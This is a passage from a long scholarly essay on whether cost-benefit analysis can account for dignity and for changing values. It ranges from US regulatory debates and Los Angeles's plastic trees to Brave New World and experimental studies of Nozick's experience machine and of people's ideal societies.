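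The law professor Lisa Heinzerling attacked this analysis in an essay that the Center for Progressive Reform republished. She argued that cost-benefit analysis presumes consent, whereas rape is a crime of violence and coercion. Asking what a victim would pay to avoid rape treats it as a market exchange, which leaves out the coercion that defines it, and makes the victim responsible for buying her own safety. Congress, she wrote, had passed a Prison Rape Elimination Act, "not the Prison Rape Optimization Act". She also argued that the exercise was pointless, because the final rule did not mention the 17 categories, the standards would have been the same without them, and OIRA could have waived the requirement.

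Her objection to willingness to pay is especially strong here, because what people will pay depends on what they have, and many prisoners have almost nothing. Asking how much they would accept avoids that problem, but many people would refuse any sum, and an analyst cannot include a refusal in an average.

The mistake about physical force is harder to interpret. Because the Department had to publish its ranking, critics could see the mistake and get it corrected. If officials had just assumed that rape without force was less serious, the assumption might have shaped the standards unnoticed. But the Department only produced the ranking because the method called for one. If Heinzerling is right that the analysis had no effect on the standards, the pricing did not weaken prisoners' protection. Her complaint must then be that it was wrong to think about rape in this way at all.

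### Whether dignity should have a price

In *Dignity as a value in agency cost-benefit analysis*, the legal scholar Bayefsky develops that complaint into a general case against pricing dignity, based on three arguments.

The first is that dignity is too closely bound up with other goods to price separately. If a survey found that people would pay a dollar to use the redesigned toilets, the dollar would cover safety and independence as well as dignity. Bayefsky accepts that other values have a similar problem, but thinks it is less severe for them. For example, donations to save a local park plausibly show what people would pay for that park.

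Bayefsky's second and more serious argument is that a price, however high, gives dignity the wrong kind of value. She allows officials to weigh dignity against a cost in dollars as long as they do not convert dignity itself into dollars. One objection is that if the Department decides dignity justifies spending $19 million a year, it has in effect priced dignity at $19 million a year or more. Bayefsky replies that when officials weigh a value without pricing it, something remains that the money does not settle. A buyer who pays the market price for a sack of flour owes the seller nothing more. But a town that decides it cannot afford an accessible toilet can still acknowledge that its disabled residents have lost something that the savings do not make up for.

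Bayefsky mentions that pricing dignity might also insult people or encourage them to see more of life as something for sale. Her own objection is that a price misrepresents dignity even if it has neither effect.

Her third argument is that analysts tend to reuse a price from one context in another. An analyst who had a figure for the humiliation of needing help to use a toilet might be tempted to apply it to body searches at airports, although the two have little in common. Bayefsky would prefer officials to describe in words what dignity involves in each case.

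The legal scholar Arden Rowell takes a different view, which Bayefsky discusses at length. Rowell agrees that many important things are incommensurable with money, but points out that people still spend money to secure them. Parents, for example, pay for safer car seats without thinking that a child's life has a price. Regulators can therefore use willingness to pay as a "partial valuation", which captures only some of what people care about. Rowell argues that declaring that a child's life cannot be monetised amounts to acting as if people would spend nothing to protect it.

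Bayefsky answers that refusing to think of something in terms of money is not the same as being willing to spend nothing on it. She is right about what the refusal means, but Rowell has a point about its practical effect, because the humiliation that the Department of Justice could not price counted for zero when it added up the benefits of its accessibility rules. The break-even analysis brought humiliation back into the decision, though the total still left it out. Rowell also accepts that dignity may be an exception because, like a gift, it could arguably lose its value if people exchanged it for money.

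In *Moral Commitments in Cost-Benefit Analysis* (2017), Eric Posner and Cass Sunstein go further than Rowell and propose that agencies count what people would pay to see their moral values respected, even when those people are not directly affected. Someone who can walk may still be distressed to live in a country where wheelchair users need a stranger's help in the toilet. The two sets of toilet provisions left about $52 million a year in costs to justify, which would be covered if 200 million people were each willing to pay 26 cents a year. Posner and Sunstein argue that such distress is a real and possibly very large loss of welfare, and that an agency that ignores it may be acting arbitrarily, but they do not claim that it is the main reason to protect anyone.

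One difficulty is that people have bad moral commitments as well as good ones, and some might pay to keep disabled people out of sight. Posner and Sunstein reply that the law excludes certain commitments, but then the law decides which values count before anyone measures them. Their method also measures how much people care about dignity now, so dignity would count for less if they stopped caring about it. The subjects of Tocqueville's mild despot, for example, would pay nothing to get self-government back.

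Surveys of willingness to pay, like other surveys, miss values that nobody has put into words. They can also miss the people who feel most strongly, because those people may refuse to answer, as the villagers did about their graveyard. Economists often classify such refusals as protests and exclude them, so the average comes from the people who objected least to the question.

Critics from disability studies and disability law focus on the analysts themselves. In *Hedonic Damages, Hedonic Adaptation, and Disability* (2007), Samuel Bagenstos and Margo Schlanger discussed research showing that people without disabilities expect disability to make life much less happy than disabled people report. They were writing about damages in court, but the same mistake could affect regulation. An official who imagines that life in a wheelchair is miserable may put a high value on preventing disability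 and a low value on a wider toilet room, because he thinks the real misfortune is the disability, which the room doesn't change.

This criticism applies to break-even analysis as much as to pricing, since someone has to judge whether $2.20 a visit is plausible. The Department relied on a panel of experts and its own experience, but it could also have asked wheelchair users. Their answers would need care too, because people who have needed help for years may be so used to it that they report little humiliation, and they may also have a reason to name a high figure, since others will pay for the work. But unlike most analysts, they know what it is like to use the toilets in a wheelchair.

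### What American law now requires

A few months after the toilet rule, Executive Order 13563 added human dignity to the official instructions for agencies. The order, published in January (Federal Register, 2011), directs agencies to quantify costs and benefits as accurately as they can. It permits but does not require them to consider human dignity, fairness, equity and who gains or loses from a rule, even where these are "difficult or impossible to quantify". No one can go to court to enforce the order.

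The order still stands. The Social Security Administration's *Rescission of Obsolete Regulations Addressing Drug Addiction and Alcoholism* (2026) and a disability rule that the Department of Justice issued the same month both treat it as in force. OMB's *Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14192* (2025) confirms that Executive Order 12866 of 1993, which the order supplements, remains the main one on regulatory review. Agencies must therefore consider benefits as well as costs even when they repeal a regulation.

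OMB's detailed instructions, set out in a document called Circular A-4, have changed twice. The 2003 version recommends break-even analysis when effects that an agency cannot quantify are likely to be important. In November 2023 OMB replaced it with a longer text, as the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* (2023) describes. The treatment of unquantified effects was one of the notable changes on which OMB sought expert advice, according to *What OIRA Peer Reviewers Advised Regarding Notable Proposed Updates to Circular A-4*. President Trump revoked the Biden order behind the revision after returning to office, and in February 2025 OMB withdrew the new text and reinstated the old one. The return to the 2003 version matters less for dignity than it might seem, because an agency that wants to repeat the toilet calculation still has official encouragement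 to do so.

But agencies do not always take that opportunity. The Department of Justice's *Extension of Compliance Dates for Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability* (2026) gave state and local governments another year to make their websites and apps accessible to disabled people. The Department estimated that the delay would save $2.775 billion over ten years. Part of the saving comes from paying the large initial cost later, and the rest from one fewer year of running costs within the ten-year period. The delay also means one fewer year of accessible websites in that period, but the Department wrote that it was unable to quantify the effect on benefits. It acknowledged that a disabled person might have to request a readable copy of a document and wait for it. When it cited the permission to discuss values that are hard to quantify, it did not mention dignity.

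The Department explained that it thought many governments would have missed the original deadline, so some of the benefits would have come late anyway. It also wanted governments to spend their money on websites rather than lawsuits. But its estimate of the savings assumes that governments would have paid the whole initial cost on time. If many would have been late, the Department overstated the savings as well as the lost benefits. The delay is worthwhile only if disabled people lose less from it than governments actually save, but the Department did not attempt a break-even analysis.

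Unpriced values can also count in favour of removing regulations. OMB's *Streamlining the Review of Deregulatory Actions* (2025) gives agencies White House advice on how to justify repeals. The memorandum allows them to rely on qualitative factors such as private liberty and market freedom, according to Morgan Lewis' *Speeding Up Deregulation* (2025), but the Eno Center for Transportation's *Implementing the Deregulatory Agenda* notes that it also warns them not to avoid quantification where it is possible. Agencies can reasonably consider liberty, which has as good a claim as dignity to be a value that cost-benefit analysis neglects. But an agency that counts a business owner's freedom without pricing it has no good reason to ignore a customer's humiliation.

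A value can also lose a number that it already had. In January 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency announced that it would stop putting a monetary value on the health benefits of its air pollution rules while it looked for better methods, saying that the old figures had suggested more certainty than the evidence justified. Critics accused it of valuing human life at zero dollars. Mondaq's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026) partly defends the agency on the grounds that Congress told it to set these standards without weighing the costs to industry against priced health benefits, so removing the price does not change the legal test. The agency will still estimate how much each rule reduces emissions. Its officials will then have to weigh tons of pollution against dollars, judging for themselves how much illness the tons represent and how much that illness matters.

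## How a transformation changes the values used to judge it

Early in 1972, Los Angeles County lined a 1.68-mile stretch of Jefferson Boulevard with more than 900 plastic trees and shrubs. According to *The Real Race Never Ends in L.A* (Los Angeles Times, 1997), the county said there wasn't enough earth along the road for real ones. The plants cost $74,504 to install, and Time reported that nobody would have to water or prune them. Garden clubs feared for the city's reputation, and schoolchildren worried that birds would have nowhere to nest. Someone set fire to many of the trees and sawed up others. The county replaced them, but Time soon reported that the county supervisors had decided to sign no more contracts for plastic plants. The county removed all the plastic plants in 1976.

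A cost-benefit analyst might have treated the protests as another real factor that is hard to price. But people's objections may also depend on what they grew up with. If the county had kept the plastic trees for fifty years and planted more of them everywhere, perhaps nobody would have minded.

### Krieger and Tribe

The planner Martin Krieger had raised the question before the county planted anything. *What's Wrong With Plastic Trees?* (Krieger, 1971) examined the reasons for preserving natural environments, and he published his argument under the same title in *Science* in 1973. He argued that people learn to want rare natural places. This is plausible, since many English travellers of the seventeenth century thought the Alps ugly. Even famous natural sights can be partly artificial, and one of Krieger's examples was Niagara Falls. Engineers control how much water flows over the falls,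 and in 1969 they shut off the American side for months to study the rocks at its foot.

Krieger guessed that very little was wrong with plastic trees. He reasoned that if people learn what to want, a government can influence what they learn so that they come to want environments that are cheap to provide. Advertising and social custom could give artificial places the significance that people now find in wild ones, and more groups could then have access to places they find significant.

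Laurence Tribe replied in *Ways Not to Think About Plastic Trees* (1974) that if policy analysts recognise only human wants, anyone who defends a forest has to name a want that the forest satisfies. She may feel an obligation to living things, but she will have to talk about recreation instead. Her case weakens as technology gets better at satisfying such wants artificially. She may also come to think of her sense of obligation as a taste for hiking, because that is how she has had to describe it.

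Tribe also claimed that a choice can change the people who make it. A city that plants plastic trees helps shape what its citizens will later think of plastic trees, so it cannot treat their wants as fixed when it chooses. He thought freedom includes choosing what to want. But people need reasons for that choice, and he thought these had to come from principles they feel bound by, even though the principles develop over time.

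Tribe's reply defeats one defence of Krieger's policy. If a government teaches people to enjoy plastic trees, their enjoyment can't show that the teaching was right. But the reply doesn't show that real trees are better, and Krieger could ask why Tribe's principles, which develop over time, might not come to favour plastic ones. In *When Values Conflict*, a 1976 book that contains a later version of the essay, Tribe described a San Francisco hotel lobby with more than 100 real trees and recorded birdsong from speakers hidden in the branches. He did not claim that such things were the most urgent environmental problem.

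Tastes also do not always adapt to what is available. Around 1970, the nearby city of Lawndale laid artificial grass along the middle of Hawthorne Boulevard. Nearly 25 years later, some people were still calling the place "Astrodale", according to the Los Angeles Times' *No Middle-of-Road Praise for Median* (1994). This is weak evidence against Krieger, because the plastic had gone bald and faded, and presumably nobody had tried to give it any significance. Drivers could also compare it every day with the real grass and cypress trees on the northern half of the road.

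### How values change

In Aesop's fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. The political theorist Jon Elster used the fable in *Sour Grapes* (1983) to explain adaptive preferences, which form when people stop wanting something because they cannot have it. The change spares them frustration and happens without their noticing. Elster distinguished it from deliberately training oneself to want less, as Stoics and Buddhists do.

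The economist Amartya Sen often cited a health survey carried out near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Almost half of the widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, but only 2.5% of the widows did, although Sen had good reason to think the widows were worse off. The widows had probably learned to expect little. In a city without real trees, people could adapt in the same way and become content with plastic ones, even without an advertising campaign.

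Values can also change while the original option remains available. In *Value Capture*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes a relative who went on a long holiday in Europe with two friends, John and Shelley. She had looked forward to operas and long dinners, but her friends turned down the opera because it involved too little walking, and cancelled dinners when their fitness trackers showed too few steps. Nguyen guesses that they never decided that steps mattered more than art or friendship, but put steps first because only steps had a clear score.

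Nguyen defines value capture as what happens when someone with rich or still unformed values meets a simplified version of them, usually a number, and lets it dominate her decisions without adapting it to her own life. He takes one example from *Engines of Anxiety* (2016), by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder. Before an American magazine began ranking law schools, applicants often had to ask themselves what they wanted from a legal career, because some schools trained corporate lawyers while others served poor communities. Afterwards, most applicants just tried to get into the highest-ranked school that would take them, and seemed to care about the ranking itself. Many schools also gave up their distinctive missions, but Nguyen treats that mainly as a response to incentives, because a school that fell in the rankings lost donations and applicants.

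Governments can also be drawn into pursuing a ranking for its own sake. When the United Nations first published its Human Development Index, which ranks countries by quality of life, the committee that produced it warned that the ranking was a gross oversimplification. Governments largely ignored the warning and competed for higher places, though no reward depended on their rank.

Value capture can be hard to detect. An academic may say throughout his career that he cares about wisdom, but gradually start judging his articles by how often other people cite them. Nguyen calls this application capture, because only the way the academic applies the value has changed. If a survey asked him what he valued, his answer would not reveal the change. The same could happen to the hospital board that looks only at waiting times. At first its members neglect kindness, but after enough years they may sincerely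 believe that good care means short waits.

Nguyen objects to only some uses of numbers. Someone who counts her steps for a few months and then asks whether she feels better still controls how she uses the count. He also accepts that a shared measure is sometimes worth its drawbacks, as with carbon emissions, where countries have to coordinate. In his later book *The Score* (2026), he contrasts institutional metrics with games, whose players care intensely about points for an evening and can then stop.

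Technology can also change moral standards, a process the philosopher Tsjalling Swierstra and his colleagues call techno-moral change. The contraceptive pill weakened a practical reason for disapproving of sex outside marriage. The mechanical ventilator kept hearts beating in patients whose brains had permanently stopped working, which led doctors and legislators to reconsider the definition of death. In *Exploring Techno-Moral Change* (2009), Swierstra, Dirk Stemerding and Marianne Boenink imagined a pill that cures obesity. They began with current attitudes to weight, worked out which moral arguments the pill would provoke, and asked how those arguments might plausibly end. Such a pill might lead people to blame anyone who stayed fat, or to stop admiring thinness because it no longer took effort.

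In *Axiological Futurism*, the legal scholar John Danaher proposes a systematic study of how human values might change. He complains that forecasters often imagine enormous changes in technology while assuming that people will still value roughly what they value now. Yet most societies once treated slaves and women as morally inferior to property-owning men. Danaher thinks that even someone who believes in timeless moral truths should expect values to change, because people's awareness of those truths changes. People may also keep an old value but change their view of what it requires, for example by coming to think that justice requires progressive taxation.

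Critics may object that we are too attached to our own morality to imagine another. Psychologists have found that people resist imagining worlds in which different moral rules hold. Danaher replies that historians and anthropologists manage to describe outlooks they don't share. Such descriptions are good enough for predicting values, but they don't establish which values to prefer.

### Whose verdict counts

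Suppose a society can stay as it is or undergo a transformation. Staying the same is better by the values its people hold now, but the transformed society is better by the values people will hold afterwards. Neither group is wrong about the facts. We cannot settle which society is better by asking what people want, because the answer depends on when we ask. Asking how well people's wants are satisfied doesn't help either, since each group could have exactly the society it prefers. People might be happier in the transformed society, but opponents of the change may deny that happiness matters most.

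Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World* (1932) describes such a transformation. The World State grows people in bottles, trains them to like the work of their caste, and supplies a drug called soma for any remaining unhappiness, so almost everyone is content. In a scene close to Krieger's proposal, nurses give babies electric shocks when they crawl towards books and flowers, because people who love nature can enjoy it without buying anything. The state teaches them to dislike the countryside but love country sports, which require equipment and transport. Krieger had advertising in mind, and only interventions he considered responsible, but in both cases a government shapes what people want to suit what the economy can supply.

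Perhaps a transformation should be judged by the values people held before it. The people who must decide have no other values to decide with, and most readers of *Brave New World* are horrified by the World State. But those earlier values depend on the date chosen. In the novel's history, England at first bans teaching children in their sleep, which later becomes one of the World State's main methods. After a devastating war with anthrax bombs, the survivors are willing to let the state control even their appetites. Yet many of them rebel when it forces them to consume, and the authorities machine-gun 800 followers of the simple life in north London. Anyone who favours the earlier values has to say which of these moments they should come from. Also, if earlier people always had the final say, the men who ran most countries in 1800 could have forbidden votes for women forever.

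The later view has the advantage of coming from people who will live in the new society. But the World State produces their approval deliberately, so that approval is evidence only that the training worked. The philosopher Bernard Williams proposed that people's acceptance of a system of power does not help to justify it if the system itself produced that acceptance by coercion. The shocks the World State gives babies are a clear case of such coercion. The later view also gives a planner almost no guidance, because enough training could make people approve of almost any future, including incompatible ones.

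A third possibility is to allow only changes that people would accept both before and after. This would rule out the World State if people were asked before the war. But if the planners can make later people approve of anything, the later approval adds nothing, and only the earlier view decides, with all its faults. The rule would also have protected slavery for as long as slaveholders objected to abolition. Counting the enslaved as well would have been fairer, but they and the slaveholders would still have disagreed.

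A series of small changes can also produce a society that the first generation would have rejected with disgust, even if each generation accepts the next step and later approves of it. For example, people might take a mild drug for grief, then give it to anxious children, and much later design children who never grieve. The first generation would accept the first step and perhaps the second, but would have no say in the third.

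We could also ask people who have known both the older society and the transformed one. In *Utilitarianism*, John Stuart Mill suggested that the more valuable of two pleasures is the one preferred by almost everyone who has experienced both. Three characters in *Brave New World* meet something like this condition, and they disagree. Linda grew up in the World State but was stranded for years on a reservation in New Mexico, where people live in older ways. She longs to go back, and when she does, she takes the drug soma until it kills her. Her son John, who grew up on the reservation reading Shakespeare, finds the World State unbearable and claims the right to be unhappy. Mustapha Mond, one of the World State's rulers, has read the forbidden books and admits that his society gave up great art and free science, but he still thinks stability was worth it.

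All of them know something of the alternative, although Mond knows it mainly from books. They differ partly because each judges by values formed before the comparison. Helmholtz Watson, a gifted writer in the World State, loves the poetry of *Romeo and Juliet* when John reads it to him, but he laughs when Juliet pleads with her mother, because his upbringing has made the idea of a mother comic and indecent. The philosopher L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that some experiences both teach us what they are like and change what we care about. In such cases we can't learn what the experience is like and then judge it by our old values, because the experience may replace those values.

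Asking informed people is still the best of the four answers. It exposes factual mistakes, and disagreements among informed people show which parts of the problem information cannot solve. But it has to include a view about how the judges acquired their values, or Linda's testimony will count for as much as anyone's.

### Fears that people have since given up

All of this could make any change in values look like a loss. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates tells of a king who warns that writing will make people forgetful, because they will stop using their memories. The king was probably right that literate people memorise less. But few of them would give up writing, and they can explain why. It lets them check what someone said and learn from people who died centuries ago.

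Many people feared giving women the vote. In 1908 opponents in Britain, including the novelist Mary Ward, founded the Women's National Anti-Suffrage League. The league accepted that women could vote in local elections, but argued that national and imperial government was men's work. In vitro fertilisation (IVF) also alarmed many people before the first IVF baby was born in 1978. Some predicted serious harm to the children, and others feared that the procedure would turn having a child into a kind of manufacture. More than ten million children have since been born through IVF. Most have been healthy, and their parents appear to love them as much as other parents love theirs.

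The people of the World State approve of their society too, so approval cannot justify these changes. In each case, experience could test some of the predictions behind the fears, and people who gained something they had lacked could say what having it was like. The evidence is selective, because we remember the feared changes that turned out well and may have stopped noticing the harm the others did. Some opponents of in vitro fertilisation would also say that the birth of healthy children does not address their objection. Still, a rule of always deferring to the fears of 1908 or 1978 would have been a bad one.

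### What distinguishes learning from adaptation

Nguyen's account of how people improve their values relies on the philosopher Elijah Millgram, who argues that people try out specific goals and learn from how their lives go while pursuing them. When Nguyen took up rock climbing, he adopted the usual goal of climbing harder and harder routes, and was miserable. He then tried to do elegant climbs gracefully, and came home rested and happy. A friend had introduced him to jazz, but over the years he found his own reasons for loving it. In both cases his values came partly from other people, but the changes counted as learning because he could revise those values in response to experience.

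Soma prevents this kind of learning. People can learn from boredom and dread that their goals are bad for them, but the World State's citizens take soma whenever they feel either. Pleasant feelings are not enough to show that values are good, since a slaveholder might have felt at ease with his. Moral learning therefore has to draw on the experience of everyone a practice affects, above all those it harms.

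Elster suggested testing whether a preference reverses. Someone who moves from the country to a city may come to prefer the city. If she has learned something, she should still prefer it after moving back. If she has only got used to her surroundings, she will soon prefer the country again. This test detects much adaptation, but it misses Linda's in *Brave New World*. She lived on the reservation for years and still preferred the World State, because her training in infancy could not be reversed. A preference may therefore last because someone has lost the ability to want anything else, and not because she has learned something.

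It also matters whether people would keep the new values if they knew how those values arose and what they replaced. Supporters of women's suffrage can read its opponents without changing their minds, and schools can assign both sides. In *Brave New World*, Mustapha Mond keeps Shakespeare and the Bible locked in a safe. He explains that beautiful old things are attractive, and the state wants people to like new ones. He adds that most citizens wouldn't understand the plays anyway. That may be true, but if so, they can no longer make the comparison that could have corrected their values.

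The philosopher Charles Taylor argued that people can compare two outlooks even when they share no neutral standard, by asking whether moving from one to the other removes an error. For example, supporters of women's suffrage could explain why opponents thought women unfit for politics. The opponents had seen women without education or political experience and mistaken the effects of that lack for women's nature. They could not explain nearly as well why women who had the vote used it as competently as men.

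Mond also explains John's values. He thinks that heroism and nobility arise only where a society is badly organised, so a stable one has no use for them. This may explain why people no longer need to be heroic, but it doesn't show that anyone was wrong to admire heroes. Whether people lose anything when a value is dropped depends on why they held it. Someone who wanted trees on Jefferson Boulevard for their shade would lose nothing if the county put up a good awning. But if she wanted living things there, the fact that her grandchildren don't miss them is no reason to think she was wrong to care about them.

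## What experiments show about how people judge transformed futures

Someone who wants real trees on her street may not know whether she values their shade or that they are alive, and the reason she gives may be wrong. Experimenters can find out more by changing one feature of a choice at a time. If she still wants real trees when plastic ones give just as much shade, shade was not her only reason. Philosophers and psychologists have applied this method to imagined lives and societies.

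### The experience machine

The philosopher Robert Nozick (1974) described an "experience machine" in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* that gives people any experience they want. They float in a tank with electrodes attached to their brains, but feel as though they are writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick asked whether we should plug in for life. He told readers to ignore the question of who would service the machines, and not to stay out for other people's sake, because they could plug in too.

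Nozick assumed that most people would refuse the machine. Since it offers the best possible experiences, anyone who refuses it seems to care about something besides experience. He suggested that we want to do certain things, not just feel as if we were doing them, and to be a certain kind of person. Both wishes have more to do with meaning than with pleasure. For decades, most philosophers thought the example came close to refuting hedonism about well-being, the view that only pleasure and pain make a life better or worse for the person living it.

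Dan Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, put the case to 79 first-year marketing and philosophy students and asked them to explain their choices. Sixty-six (84%) chose reality. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, about a third of those who refused had not accepted the terms of the case. Some worried, for example, that the machine would break down. Another 9% disliked that users come out every two years in the 1974 text. Others mentioned their responsibilities to other people, which Nozick had told readers to set aside. These students may have refused the machine for reasons other than valuing reality.

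Philosophers do not seem to be much better than laypeople at following the instructions. Löhr compared the two groups in *The experience machine and the expertise defense*. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, among those who chose reality, 46% of the philosophers and 39% of the laypeople had rejected or embellished some part of the story.

Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven (2018) used a shorter version of the case, and 71% of their subjects refused the machine. When they offered a pill instead, acceptance rose from 29% to 53%. Someone who takes the pill feels wonderful whatever happens, but still lives in the real world among real people. The increase suggests that many people refuse the machine because it would cut them off from the world, though a pill is also more familiar than a tank. Nearly half still refused the pill, though, and they cannot have done so to stay in touch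 with reality. Perhaps they wanted their feelings to fit events, so that they would still grieve at a friend's funeral.

### Whether people just prefer what they already have

Another explanation is status quo bias, a preference for a state of affairs only because it is the present one. Felipe De Brigard (2010) tested for it in *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?* by reversing the case, much as Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord's reversal test does for other choices. He asked students to imagine learning that they had spent their whole lives in a machine and could now leave it. Twenty-four students answered each of the main versions. Three chose to leave when their real life outside was in a maximum-security prison, and half chose to leave when it was the life of a multimillionaire artist in Monaco. In another version, students learned only that life outside was not at all like the life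 they knew, and 59% chose to stay in the machine.

We can roughly estimate how many people would just stay where they are if we assume that Weijers's and De Brigard's students were alike and that nobody would move just for the sake of moving. On those assumptions, 41% would choose reality whether they started in it or in the machine, 16% would choose the machine either way, and the remaining 43% would stay wherever they were. The status quo would then have a very strong influence, but people with a settled preference for reality would still outnumber those with a settled preference for the machine by more than two to one. However, the groups were small and the two cases differ in other ways. De Brigard's machine offered no special pleasures, and leaving it meant losing everyone the students had ever known.

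De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, argues that aversion to risk may also influence the choice of whether to enter Nozick's machine. He points to people who find meaning and fulfilment in simulated settings, such as the online world Second Life. Unlike people in Nozick's machine, however, they meet other real people there and can log off.

Weijers objected that De Brigard's reversed scenario was still open to status quo bias, now in favour of the machine. In his own version, a stranger called Boris finds out that he has spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, without ever noticing the switches. Nearly all his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine. He must now choose the machine or reality for the rest of his life. When Weijers asked roughly 80 students which choice would be best for Boris himself, 55% picked the machine.

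That is about 40 percentage points more than accepted Nozick's original offer. Weijers (2018), in *Experience Machine Experiments*, divides the increase into three steps. Removing irrelevant features of the story added 16 points, choosing for a stranger instead of oneself added 12, and splitting the stranger's past between the two lives added another 12. Only the last step targeted status quo bias alone, so the bias may explain less of the increase than the debate suggests.

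People may judge a stranger's future differently from their own because they think more clearly when they are not personally involved, or because they overlook things in a stranger's life that they would insist on in their own. A son may choose the safest care home for his father, for example, and later want something quite different for himself. Governments nearly always choose for strangers, so if the second explanation is right, officials who sincerely try to judge what is best for citizens will tend to give them more comfort and less meaning than the officials would choose for themselves.

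### How much pleasure reality is worth

Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, argued that these experiments did not test what they claimed to, because someone who thinks the machine is best for Boris may also value reality but think that much more pleasure outweighs it. De Brigard's results fit this idea, since far more students said they would leave the machine for Monaco than for prison. Rowland therefore gave 81 online workers a new version in which Boris would be equally happy either way, and 73 chose the real life. Of the eight who chose the machine, seven had ticked the wrong box or believed that the machine would be safer or more enjoyable.

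The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy criticises the study because participants could not answer that the two lives were equally good. Rowland had considered this objection and reported that only one of the 73 participants gave an explanation consistent with that answer. A more serious problem is that choosing the real life in this version means giving up no pleasure. Even a hedonist who is 99% sure of his theory should choose it, because he loses nothing if he is right and may gain something if he is wrong. The result may therefore show only that people use reality to break ties.

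But in another version, 45% still chose reality for Boris even though nearly all of his enjoyment had come from the machine. The two versions suggest that many people give reality substantial weight but that enough pleasure can outweigh it, whereas Kant held that dignity could not be traded in this way.

In his 2018 study, Weijers offered the machine to 140 online workers in the United States, and 58% turned it down. When he told another 101 that all their family and friends had already entered machines of their own and would have no further contact with them, only 32% turned it down. Many people apparently wanted to remain in reality because the people they loved were there. Participants who reported more depression were also more willing to plug in, but Weijers had tested many characteristics and had not yet corrected for the number of tests.

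| Version of the case | Who answered | Chose reality |
|---|---|---|
| Nozick's machine | 79 students | 84% |
| Stranger, far happier in the machine | about 80 students | 45% |
| Stranger, equally happy either way | 81 online workers | 90% |
| Already in the machine, prison outside | 24 students | 13% |
| Already in the machine, riches outside | 24 students | 50% |
| Updated machine | 140 online workers | 58% |
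| Updated machine, family and friends already in theirs | 101 online workers | 32% |

More people choose reality when they give up less pleasure by doing so and when it contains the people they love, as one would expect if people value several things, including pleasure. Stevenson (2018) reports in *Experience Machines, Conflicting Intuitions and the Bipartite Characterization of Well-being* that hedonists have concluded from such results that there is no widespread preference for reality. That goes too far, because the answers do not vary at random.

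### Paying for something nobody will notice

Because experience machines are so strange, it would be useful to test the same question without one. Economists usually infer what is good for people from their choices, but this can't show whether facts a person will never discover matter to their welfare, because offering them the choice would reveal those facts. Arrieta and Bolte (2023), in *Red or Blue Pill?*, solved this problem by having people choose for someone else.

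Participants in the experiment decided whether a man called Alex would receive two economics books with original handwritten notes from their authors or with fake notes that nobody could tell from the real ones. Alex preferred the originals. He would also receive a surprise bonus, and participants chose how much of it to give up, in steps of up to $50, so that he would get the originals. They chose once for the case in which Alex would learn which books he had, and once for the case in which he would never know. Someone who would give up the same amount in both cases apparently thinks that the truth matters to Alex's welfare whether or not he knows it.

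In *What You Don't Know May Hurt You*, Arrieta Zefferino classified 42% of participants as treating a person's welfare as independent of his beliefs, 22% as treating it as dependent only on his beliefs, and 29% as caring about both his beliefs and the facts. About seven in ten therefore gave some weight to a fact that would never affect the person's experience. Neither fear of machines nor attachment to a present life can explain this, and the choices involved real money.

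Participants may have been judging something other than Alex's welfare, though. Some may have thought it disrespectful to give him a forgery when he had asked for the real thing, even if he would never find out. That is also a value beyond experience, but it is closer to dignity than to welfare. The stakes were also very small, so someone who gives up $5 of another person's bonus for an authentic note may not give up years of happiness for an authentic life.

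### Judging whole societies

In *Collective futures*, Bain and colleagues (2013) examined how people judge changes to societies rather than to single lives. In eight studies, they asked a total of 595 people to imagine the year 2050 after one particular change. In the first three studies, the world had limited climate change, abortion laws had become less strict, or marijuana had become legal. In the other five, a religious group had gained power. Participants rated how this society would differ from today's in problems such as crime and inequality, development such as education and technology, and people's character and values. The researchers then compared these ratings with participants' present attitudes, such as whether they would vote for a Muslim politician.

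The expectation that people in the future society would be warmer and more moral, called benevolence, was the only one linked to support in every setting after the researchers accounted for the others. Expectations about crime, wealth or technology were not consistently linked to support.

The economist Robin Hanson went further than the studies support when he concluded that people hardly care about future poverty, freedom, disease or scientific progress, and that if they care about the future at all, it is mainly about how warm and moral its people will be. If everyone cared deeply about disease but nobody expected legal marijuana to affect it, expectations about disease would have no link with support for legalisation. The link between expected benevolence and support could also run the other way, because someone who already likes a policy may imagine that it will make people kinder. The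 existence of that link is still striking, since official forecasts contain many figures for income and technology and almost none for kindness.

In *Utopia and Ideology in Cultural Dynamics*, Kashima and Fernando report that people in different cultures expect their societies to become more competent but less warm. If people also judge futures by warmth, they will expect progress to make society worse in the way that matters most to them. That pessimism may be unfounded. In *The illusion of moral decline*, Adam Mastroianni and Daniel Gilbert (2023) found that people in at least 60 countries believe morality is declining, but that their ratings of their contemporaries' behaviour have stayed about the same for decades. A person may therefore have good reasons to value kindness and still be wrong to reject a future because they expect it to be less kind.

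Kashima and Fernando describe other experiments, in which American online workers read about two ideal societies. The science-fiction utopia was prosperous and gave everyone access to material wealth, while the green one had just enough for nobody to be poor. Participants rated the green society as warmer, freer, fairer and more democratic. Those who liked it were also more likely to donate to the Sierra Club, an environmental charity, whereas liking the science-fiction society had no such link with donations. However, people with green ideals have an obvious kind of charity to support, and it is harder to think of one for people who hope for abundant energy and space travel.

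The same review describes surveys by Matthew Hornsey and colleagues, who asked people, first in 9 countries and then in 27, how much of various good things their ideal society would have, such as friendliness, freedom, creativity, technology and security. On a scale from 0 to 100, national averages ranged from about 61 in South Korea to 84 in Mexico. The averages may be below 100 partly because people avoid the ends of any scale, or because some realised that complete freedom conflicts with complete security. But if the answers are sincere, a government that maximised every good thing on even a full list would not create the society that people described as ideal.

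Fernando, Burden and colleagues (2023), in *Profiles of an Ideal Society*, looked for common ideals in Australia, China, Britain and the United States. Most people's visions fell into four types, which the researchers called Modern Green, Primitivist, Futurist and Religious. All four types appeared in every country, but in different proportions. Forecasters who assume everyone wants the Futurist society, and argue only about how soon it will come, overlook the other three.

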